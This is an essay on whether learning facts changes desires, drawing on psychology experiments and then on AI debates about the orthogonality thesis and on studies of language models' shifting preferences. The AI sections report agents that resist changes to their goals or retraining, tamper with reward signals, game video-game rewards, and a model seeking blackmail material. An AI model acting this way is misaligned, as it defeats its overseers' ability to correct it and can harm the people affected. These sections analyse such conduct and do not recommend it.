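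Psychologists call the return of a fear after a delay "spontaneous recovery". Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 articles on it in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, but did not calculate an average size for the effect because the experiments differed too much. The usual explanation is that exposure to a face that was once paired with a shock creates a second memory, of the face without the shock, which competes with the first memory without erasing it.

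If the usual explanation is right, extinction in the psychologists' sense does not remove a fear, which is what matters for a full-information test. The fear is only held back, and it may return after a day, in a different place, or after an unexpected shock. If cravings behave the same way, this is awkward for Brandt. Suppose Edith pictures the cancer ward all Monday, has no wish to smoke by the evening, and craves a cigarette on Tuesday morning. Brandt would tell her to repeat the exercise on Tuesday, since he asks for repetition anyway. But if the craving stays away only while she keeps up the exercise, she seems to be suppressing it.

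Exposure treatment also has mixed results. Wendt and colleagues cite estimates that about a third of patients get no clinically relevant benefit from it, and another third may relapse within ten years.

It is not clear that arguing with patients would help. In *Rethinking Cognitive Mediation*, Maxwell and Tappolet discuss a 2007 review by Longmore and Worrell, who concluded that challenging patients' beliefs adds little to exposure and similar methods. In one study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, 45% of patients who had only done exposure exercises, such as touching a door handle and then not washing, had recovered three months after treatment, compared with 13% of those whose therapy included challenges to their beliefs. That gap is probably not typical, because trials comparing such exercises with purely cognitive therapy generally found no significant difference.

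Exposure also informs people, so this does not show that facts are useless. A patient who touches a door handle and stays well learns something about door handles, and learns it more vividly than a therapist could explain it.

A finding about medication is more troubling for both Hume and Brandt. Longmore and Worrell report that patients who took medication without therapy improved about as much as patients in cognitive behavioural therapy, and their beliefs changed about as much too. So when a fear and a mistaken belief disappear together, the fear may have gone first, and losing it may have made it easier to believe that there was nothing to be afraid of.

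### What removes a dislike

The students in the 2015 experiment still disliked a man's face after hearing that it no longer meant a shock. Hume could reply that this news did not contradict anything their dislike depended on. The face had come with eight shocks, and that was still true. (It is also possible that the news had a small effect. Wendt and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in ratings, but in their data the evidence of a lasting dislike was much stronger among students who had heard nothing.)

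Luck and Lipp (2017), in *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations*, tested a different kind of fact, information about a person's character. They again paired one of two men's faces with a shock, this time with 32 students, and then described the men's characters to some of them. For example, the man whose face had come with the shock was raising money for a homeless shelter, while the other was in jail for beating his pregnant girlfriend. A comparison group learned only about the men's jobs and journeys home. The students told about character now preferred the man whose face had come with the shock, and they still did after eight more showings of each face and three unannounced shocks.

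Much of this reversal happened because the students turned against the second man. Luck and Lipp therefore ran another experiment with 34 students, in which one group heard good things about the first man and only neutral things about the second. These students stopped disliking the first man but still sweated more when they saw him.

News about the shock reduced the sweating but not the dislike, while good news about the man removed the dislike but not the sweating. Each reaction changed when the students learned something relevant to it, which fits Hume's view well and would be hard to explain if reassuring information had a general calming effect. But the experiments were small and came from one research group. The pattern was also less clear in the 32-student experiment, where the difference in sweating disappeared as well. Luck and Lipp suggest that the students may have begun to expect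 the shock to follow the villain.

In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson tested the effect of a fact that changed the meaning of what people already knew. Participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things, and they formed a bad opinion of him. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Even their automatic evaluations of him, which were measured indirectly, became favourable. Praise for the man's charity work might also have given participants a reason to like him, but without showing that their dislike was a mistake.

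This is much like Hume's example of the fruit. People disliked the man because they believed he was a burglar, and they lost the dislike when they stopped believing this, without weeks of vivid repetition.

Corrections do not always work so well. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read statements about a man called John and later learned that some were untrue. Some participants had read a damaging statement, and the results were mixed on whether it still affected their impression of John after it was retracted. When a retraction fails, it may be because it only takes information away. People who hear about the fire have a new explanation of why the man was in the house, while people who hear a retraction are left wondering why anyone said such a thing about John.

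Many likes do not seem to depend on a supposition. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like something neutral, such as a brand of toothpaste, because it has appeared alongside something pleasant, such as a puppy. Brandt thought that advertising could arouse desires artificially, so he would hope to remove a liking of this sort. On his theory, it should fade if the toothpaste keeps appearing without the puppy.

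Gast and De Houwer's *The Influence of Extinction and Counterconditioning Instructions on Evaluative Conditioning Effects* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that conditioned likes and dislikes are weaker, but still substantial, after people have seen the object by itself. Most individual experiments had found no significant reduction. Counterconditioning, which pairs a liked object with something unpleasant or a disliked one with something pleasant, works more consistently. For likes of this sort, the evidence for counterconditioning is therefore better than the evidence for inhibition.

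Even the modest fading may depend on how researchers measure it. *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) reports two experiments with a total of 2,181 people. An indirect test of liking showed no sign that the effect had faded. The effect on people's own ratings faded mainly if they had already rated something, even something unrelated, before they saw the objects alone. In one experiment, it shrank by almost half in these people but hardly at all in people who had rated nothing beforehand. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, had already presented evidence that people's judgements can change while their underlying evaluation stays the same.

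Two older experiments with shocks showed a similar split. According to *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning*, repeated showings without the shock reduced people's sweating but did not affect an indirect measure of their dislike.

Gast and De Houwer also tested whether written information would work where repetition had not. Their 70 students saw no pairings, but read that one product, such as toothpaste, would appear with pleasant photographs and another, such as toilet paper, with unpleasant ones. This made them prefer the first product by 0.82 standard deviations. Among students who also read that the photographs would later stop, the preference was only 0.16. However, this reduction was no longer evident when the researchers counted only students who remembered the instructions correctly. In two further experiments with an indirect test, reading that the photographs would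 stop made no clear difference.

If reflection cannot remove such a liking either, Brandt must count it as rational, like any other desire that survives reflection. He could fairly object that nobody in these experiments reflected on where the liking came from, as he would ask Ruth to do with her ambition. A better test would have people spend several weeks reminding themselves about the puppy each time they reached for the toothpaste.

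### Habits and appetites

Wanting something is different from liking it, and psychologists often study wanting by looking at what an animal will work for. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the usual way to test for a habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, for example by pairing it with a toxin. Later they let the rat press the lever again but give it no food. If it presses much less than before, it was presumably pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, they conclude that the action has become a habit.

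A rat that keeps pressing resembles Hubin's conditioned woman with her taps. Some experiments have found that long training makes rats more likely to keep pressing, but many have not.

The effect is even harder to produce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits by overtraining people and failed each time. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra repetition made people's responses feel more automatic, but it also failed to make the responses less sensitive to a change in what they were worth. One suggestion is that a measurable habit takes weeks or months to form.

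Another way to test for a habit is to reverse the connection between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had no more success with this method in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Some apparent habits may also result from experimenters failing to devalue the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people who keep working for a reward they still value will then seem to be acting out of habit.

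People in laboratories, then, mostly stop working for something once it is no longer worth having, which fits what Hume says about wanting a means. The experiments don't rule out that some people come to want a means for its own sake, because they are much shorter than the decades a miser has to grow fond of money. A habit, in the psychologists' sense, is an action that a situation triggers whatever the person now thinks of the result. It need not involve a desire, so it may have more in common with Quinn's man who turns on radios than with a miser.

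Work on salt comes closer to a basic desire. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth when a lever appeared. The rats found the water repulsive and turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it at once, before tasting any salt in this new state.

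Earlier experiments had supported the same conclusion. The 2009 paper *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they later ran short of salt, they drank the sour or bitter liquid even though it contained no salt.

Robinson and Berridge's rats had learned nothing new about how salt tastes, and they knew that squirt of water only as horrible. If their desire had depended on learning from experience that salt was now pleasant, they would have had to taste it again first. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* sets out a theory that separates "wanting", the pull of a reward or of something that signals it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The strength of the pull depends on what the animal has learned and on the present state of its body. Similarly, people can notice that food attracts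 them much more before lunch than after it.

Hume could accept this by counting a hunger for salt among the instincts that do not arise from an expectation of pleasure. It is a bigger problem for Brandt, because it suggests the same facts may remove a desire in one bodily state and not in another. Edith might find her picture of the cancer ward decisive just after a cigarette, but much less so after ten hours without one. Brandt's late list of defects includes the influence of a temporary motivational state, so he could tell her to reflect when she is not craving a cigarette. But the rats were also in a temporary state, and it made them want something they badly needed. To explain why Edith should discount her state but the rats should not, Brandt would need to know which desires are worth having.

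### Cravings and vivid pictures

Some therapists have used a method called cue exposure to treat addiction. A drinker might repeatedly hold and smell a glass of whisky without drinking it, in the hope that the sight of whisky will eventually stop making him want some. Cynthia Conklin and Stephen Tiffany pooled trials of this method in *Applying Extinction Research and Theory to Cue-Exposure Addiction Treatments* (2002) and found that the average benefit was close to zero. They argued that therapists had paid too little attention to laboratory work on how extinguished reactions return. For example, a craving that fades in a clinic may come back in a bar.

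Warnings with pictures are closer to what Brandt had in mind than the smell of whisky, which tells a drinker nothing new. The warnings present a fact and make it vivid. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016) reports a trial in which Noel Brewer and colleagues put warnings on the cigarette packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Some packs had only a written warning, and others also had a picture of the harm smoking does. During the trial, 40% of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. At the end, 5.7% of those with pictures had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the others.

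The timing of these warnings was almost exactly what Brandt would have wanted, since a smoker sees the picture just as she reaches for a cigarette. Over the four weeks, someone who smokes twenty a day would have had more than 500 chances to look at it. The pictures did make a difference, as Hume's remarks on lively ideas would lead us to expect, but more than nine in ten of the smokers who had them did not manage a week without cigarettes by the end. Brandt could fairly say that a glance at a packet is not ideally vivid and that four weeks is not very long, but then hardly anyone will ever meet his conditions. The trial also measured what people did, not what they wanted, so some of those who quit may have craved a cigarette all week.

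In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat and Animal Products* (2021), Maya Mathur and colleagues tested a documentary about health, the environment and the treatment of farmed animals. Viewers said they intended to eat less meat. Twelve days later, however, they did not report eating less than people who had not seen it, at least when the researchers had tried to reduce the pressure to give an approved answer. The viewers' intention does not show that the film weakened their desire for meat either, because people often resolve to give up things they still want.

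## Whether learning could change the arbitrary final goal of an artificial agent

The subjects in these experiments were all people or rats. Their reactions tell us little about agents built from scratch, which need not share our disgust, boredom or desire for other people's approval. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have therefore asked whether an agent could learn everything there is to know and still pursue a goal that seems pointless to us.

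### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another's might be to calculate the digits of pi forever. The graph would also include Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, and an agent with the same goal and a thousand times his ability.

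The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple agent may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also limited to what is possible, and Bostrom does not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we liked.

The thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Whatever an agent learned would then affect only how it pursued what it already wanted. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, suppose that anyone who really believes cruelty is wrong feels some motivation to avoid it. An agent could hold that belief and also have a desire for paperclips that was always strong enough to outweigh that motivation. Second, an agent could become extremely intelligent without ever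 acquiring beliefs that motivate it. Third, an agent might have nothing much like a belief or a desire. Engineers could perhaps build a system that was very good at bringing about a certain outcome but worked so differently from a human mind that no theory about beliefs applied to it.

Anyone who appeals to an overriding desire concedes the most, because they accept that learning gave the agent a new motive and claim only that the overriding desire would always outweigh it.

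Bostrom also discusses Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and takes no side on whether he is irrational. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The man could excel at all of these: he could foresee exactly how much an operation will hurt, find the best surgeon, and have it moved to a Tuesday. If Parfit is right, the man is insensitive to certain reasons, but sensitivity to those reasons is not part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Parfit and Bostrom can both be right. Bostrom chose this narrow sense because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very effective without deserving to be called rational.

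In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the more limited claim that highly intelligent agents can *exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complicated to store and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal that no effective agent could have, even if a human society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build such an agent. They must also believe that the society could not pursue that goal effectively itself, however strongly motivated it was.

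This last consequence is very hard to believe. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we made as many paperclips as possible, we would presumably become very good at making them, but we would want them only as a means to survival. The example shows that great intelligence can serve a silly end, but not quite that an intelligent agent could want such an end for its own sake.

### A paperclip calculation

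Suppose that an agent values only paperclips, and values each one as much as the last. Its utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, is then just the number of paperclips in that outcome. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results. If *e* is everything it has learned so far, the expected utility of an action *a* is

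EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × U(*o*),

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The agent has to choose between two machines for tomorrow's work. The old machine will certainly make 1,000 paperclips. The new one will make 3,000 if it is sound and none if it is faulty, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is sound. The expected utility is 1,000 for the old machine and 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800 for the new one, so the agent chooses the new one.

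Then a warning light comes on, as it does in 10% of sound machines and 60% of faulty ones. The probability that this machine is sound falls to (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. The expected utility of using the new machine is now 0.2 × 3,000 = 600, so the agent switches to the old one.

The agent's preference for the new machine was derivative, and it ended as promptly as Hume's longing for the fruit. But the agent's utility function did not change. An outcome with 3,000 paperclips still has a utility of 3,000, and one with none still has a utility of 0.

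Next, the agent learns that the old machine leaks poison into a river that supplies a village with water. The agent's utility function does not include the villagers' welfare, so a thousand paperclips have a utility of 1,000 whether the village is healthy or dead, and the agent keeps using the old machine. Then it learns that the villagers have a 50% chance of shutting down the old machine before it has made anything. The expected utility of using that machine falls to 500, so the agent goes back to the new one, which still has an expected utility of 600. Someone who saw only this last choice might well conclude that the agent had come to care about the villagers.

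Showing the agent photographs of the village every day for a month would make no difference. A photograph affects this agent only as evidence, and once it knows what the poison does, another picture of the same thing does not change its probabilities. The vividness and repetition that Brandt calls for would therefore have no effect.

All of this assumes that learning updates only beliefs. In the formula, what the agent has learned affects the probabilities but never the utilities. The calculation therefore cannot prove that facts are unable to change a final goal, because anyone who uses the formula has already assumed that they can't. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, and doubts the popular argument that every sufficiently optimized agent must maximize expected utility.

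The calculation describes a coherent kind of agent whose goal would not change if it learned more ordinary facts about paperclips or villages. Armstrong considers the orthogonality thesis trivially true of agents with a separate utility function, since a designer could replace one function with another. He recognizes that the thesis needs more argument for neural networks, evolved programs and human beings, which have no separate utility function.

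### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite its own utility function and is prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from taking up conservation, it will keep its goal.

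An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them. Bostrom calls this incentive goal-content integrity. It does not extend to subgoals, which a sensible agent will drop whenever it learns of better ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why this incentive makes it hard to teach an agent its values gradually. The agent must begin with some motivation, or it would have none to learn, but most of the values it might begin with would lead it to resist changes to them.

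Bostrom lists some exceptions, in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it. It might want to please somebody who has preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter.

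Häggström gives a more dramatic exception. A more powerful agent, devoted to ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. If the captive refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive agrees, the captor will make a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain, and look after it. The captive works out which answer leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an agent whose goals others can partly observe might change them in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail.

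Learning a fact can therefore lead an agent to give up a final goal. But the captive learned about the effects of *having* its goal, and nothing it learned counts against paperclips. It gives up the goal because doing so serves that goal, much like in the paradox of happiness. Hubin's view already allows for this.

An agent may be unable to keep its goal even if it has an incentive to. Engineers might retrain it whether or not it wants them to. But the agent would not lose its goal by learning a fact, just as Edith would not learn anything about smoking from a surgeon who removed her craving for cigarettes.

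People protect their goals much less carefully than Bostrom's agents would. Bostrom suggests this may often be because we do not know exactly what our goals are. We also sometimes choose to change them. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom thinks such a person may already have another final value, such as becoming someone who cares about another person in this way.

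### When the object of a goal does not exist

The expected utility formula assumes a list of possible outcomes. Hume's first sense of an unreasonable passion, which concerns things that do not exist, suggests how that list could be wrong.

Edith still wants to be safe after she stops believing in vampires. But an agent's *final* goal might refer to something that does not exist. The LessWrong entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. If she wanted to serve God for its own sake, she has no deeper desire from which she could work out what to do instead.

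An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the world can be in. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can no longer tell how good any state of the world is, and it cannot plan until it decides what its goal means.

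One way to avoid the problem is to define an agent's goal entirely by its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on a reward signal may tamper with whatever produces that signal.

He proposes translating the old goal into the new ontology, and tests this on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

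De Blanc's program looks for the translation that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, it should end up roughly where the new model predicts. The two models should also predict roughly the same observations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth place with the old third. It divided the new middle place between the old second and third places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else has a utility of 0, which is what most people would expect.

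The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. That place was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no place in the new corridor is both. De Blanc's translation gives a utility of 1 to the fourth place, which is one step from the right end, and about 0.5 to the third, which is two steps from the left. An agent that had cared about its distance from the left end would prefer the third. The agent cannot find out which distance it cared about by measuring the corridor more carefully, because its old goal did not distinguish between them.

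The facts undermined this goal but did not determine what should replace it. De Blanc's program could select a replacement only because he had specified what makes a good translation. For example, it should ignore how the places are labelled and match two nearly identical models almost place for place. These requirements are sensible, but an agent could not discover them by studying corridors. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model of the world.

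Bostrom mentions de Blanc's problem in a footnote, as a case in which an agent changes how it *represents* its goal. That is fair when one translation of the goal is clearly the best. If several are equally good, there may be no fact about which of the resulting goals is the old one, and it is then hard to argue that learning has changed only the agent's beliefs.

This is an exception, though probably a narrow one, to the assumption behind the paperclip calculation and to Hubin's claim that only derivative desires can depend on a mistake of the kind Hume had in mind. People who learned that tables are mostly empty space still wanted tables, because nothing they wanted from a table depended on its being solid throughout. A goal about paperclips would probably survive a revolution in physics for the same reason. The exception also does not show that the lost goal was a bad one. The believer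 has learned that there is no God to serve, but this does not settle whether serving God would have been worthwhile if there had been one.

### Would a very intelligent agent see that its goal is pointless?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning in a standard argument about the dangers of AI. It means skill at achieving goals in the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, but in the prediction that a superintelligent system would escape human control, it means general intelligence, which covers everything that people can think about. As Häggström reports their argument, people can think about whether their goals are worth having, so a system that surpassed us at everything could too. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could work out everything relevant to winning a board game would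 stop before seeing that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

Someone could add that such an agent would know a great deal of mathematics. If truths about what is worth wanting are like mathematical truths, as Parfit thought, it would be strange for the agent to discover only the mathematical ones.

Häggström replies by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and accepting it. An intelligent agent can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. An AI that wants only to win at the board game Go can likewise consider the thought that killing everyone would have negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the thought is false, other things being equal, and the AI will reject it. If "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or more suffering, the AI can accept the thought and still not care.

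This reply works only if understanding a truth about what is good or bad would never be enough to motivate the agent. Häggström calls the alternative the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical about this combination but does not rule it out.

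Häggström also admits that an earlier argument of his was partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not recognize a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that such an agent would never have been a paperclip maximizer, only one with the goal of making paperclips until something better came along. But this answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which Lindenfors was questioning.

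Moral realism alone would not establish Müller and Cannon's conclusion. *Against Coercion* (2026) estimates only a "decent chance" that people and AI would come to agree about values if moral truths were as real as mathematical ones, because what those truths are and how anyone discovers them would still be open questions.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* focuses on the step from knowledge to motivation. Many philosophers accept moral internalism, which here means the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral therefore rests on fairly popular views.

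Dung argues that expecting an agent to care about morality once it has learned ethics misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists usually accept that a professor could write excellent papers about the wrongness of cruelty and be completely unmoved by it, but they deny that she would sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong. Similarly, a superintelligent agent might answer every moral question perfectly and then turn everyone into paperclips, and an internalist could deny only that its answers expressed sincere moral judgments.

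This seems a good reply, and Parfit could accept it too. He could say that the paperclip maximizer makes a mistake about what matters, as Martin does, and that no amount of intelligence in Bostrom's sense would correct it.

Dung also considers the objection that people often revise their final goals after reflection. He suggests that people's truly final goals may be drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because people want many other things for their own sake, including friendship and knowledge. He also suggests that artificial agents may differ from us in this respect. That is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible.

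### Can intelligence develop without particular values?

An agent might be unable to become very intelligent without acquiring certain values. Dung discusses a 2020 paper in which Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other. Railton draws partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He does not conclude that every superintelligence would have to be moral.

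Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues from evolution that knowledge and values developed together. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the bitter taste is both a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a motive for getting rid of it. The animal does not first form a neutral picture of the berry and then consult its preferences. Heylighen thinks such values work as filters that direct an animal's attention to the few things that matter.

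He thinks any intelligent agent needs such filters because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An agent that cared only about paperclips, and tried to work out how every possible course of events would affect their number, would never make any.

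Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, avoid the problem by generating plausible continuations of existing text. Heylighen argues that they learned what is plausible from human writing, and absorbed human values along with human knowledge. He thinks that if someone asked such a model to design a system to maximize paperclip production, there is no chance it would propose feeding human beings into the factory. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

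Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because chess programs can beat any human player and their only goal is to win. They estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win and concentrate on those, so they do not have to examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. A paperclip maximizer would similarly need to learn what matters for making paperclips, but it would not have to care about any of this for its own sake. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts are usually specific to one problem and do not carry over to others. That is true of the shortcuts used in chess, but an agent can have even a very general sense of what is relevant without sharing anyone's values, just as a good swindler notices what his victims care about and uses it to rob them.

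Heylighen also seems too confident in human writing as a guide to decent behavior, since it includes many crime novels. He himself warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. If so, a continuation that a model rates as plausible is not always decent.

Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers specify a reward and a system learns to earn as much of it as possible. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, with some limits, such as that the reward must not be too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended. If the reward determines a system's final goal, its goal and its skill can vary independently in such cases. But video games are very limited, so these cases do not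 show that the same would be true of an agent with the full range of human abilities.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that superintelligences with odd motivations are possible from stronger claims about the AI that people will actually build. Heylighen's argument is more persuasive against the stronger claims. A system that learned almost everything from human writing will probably begin with concerns similar to human ones. That makes it unlikely to be a pure paperclip maximizer, but it does not show that building one is impossible.

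Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, imagines an agent's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it can come to rest in only one place. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of resting places, and an agent's starting point would determine which one it reached. Reflection would then change many goals without leading every agent to the same one.

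### Experiments on language models

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether the preferences language models express are stable. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, politics, and whether to comply with unsafe requests. The models then debated the question, listened to another model trying to persuade them, or read about the topic, before the researchers asked the original question again.

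After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, 54.7% of the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 had shifted, as had 24.9% of those of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. When models read up to 80,000 words by political writers and public figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, xAI's Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% of its stated beliefs and GPT-5 in 13.5%. To test behavior, the researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a certain tool implied taking a side. These choices changed too. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's choices shifted considerably more than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5's shifted less.

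If the models were responding mainly to facts, we would expect information to change their answers more than other kinds of persuasion, but the results were mixed. Information shifted 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, and appeals to the views of elites shifted 64.4%. For Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%, but appeals to empathy shifted slightly more of its beliefs than information did. For OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B, information and elites each shifted 24.4%, and DeepSeek V3.1 shifted slightly more in response to elites than to information. When asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a choice between two sides, GPT-5 moved further in response to appeals to values than to information. Prestige, which Brandt excluded from his procedure, shifted at least as many stated beliefs as information did in two of the four models.

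*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the setting in which someone uses a model changes the preferences it expresses far more than rewording a question or reordering the options does. Preferences changed mostly on subjective matters, such as trade-offs between harms or the model's own preservation, while answers with a more objective basis stayed the same. A neutral setting produced a distinct set of preferences rather than an average of those in the other settings.

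In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger and more capable models have more coherent ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing seven versions of each of 100 statements, from the least to the most desirable. One set might range from a medicine that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the cure over a new library at least as often as it chooses the weak medicine over the library. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41.3% of comparisons. Letting it reason first raised this to 58.6%, but a smaller version of the same model reached 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure,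 but these results do not suggest that models automatically acquire more coherent values as they get larger.

A model's account of its own reasons is not a reliable guide either. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other respects. A simple statistical model based on a language model's earlier choices predicted its later ones 80.4% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But the feature that the language model reported as most important was the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found a similar gap in five families of small models. The values that a model seemed to favour in short answers correlated only weakly with those it favoured in longer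 ones.

### What a changed answer could mean

An agent can change its answer about what it prefers without changing its final goal. The paperclip maximizer kept the same goal when it switched machines twice, but if asked which machine it preferred, it would have given a different answer after each switch. A language model may also change its answer because a conversation has given it new premises, or because agreement has become the most plausible continuation after 80,000 words in favour of one side.

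Geng and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without certain text in front of it, while the model itself stayed the same. If someone deletes the text, the earlier answers should return, much as Edith's craving may return the morning after she has pictured the cancer ward. A system with a lasting memory might carry the change into later conversations, which is one of the researchers' worries, but even then its memory might have changed without its goals changing. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) distinguishes the values a model expresses, which vary with the context and the course of its reasoning, from a more stable core in what it learned during training. If that is right, even a large change in the model's answers may leave the core unchanged.

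The models' answers shifted after conservative reading and also after progressive reading. If the models had been correcting a mistake about values, we would expect the changes to favour one side. This weakens any attempt to use these results against the orthogonality thesis by arguing that intelligent systems change their values when they hear good arguments.

The thesis is about final goals, and a system whose preferences depend on the setting may not have one. Dung mentions an argument that a system trained only to imitate examples cannot have goals. An unstable preference is therefore not an example of a final goal that learning the facts either corrected or left unchanged. For the same reason, the results may not support the thesis, though others might think they do because a system that can express almost any value seems to show that intelligence is compatible with any value.

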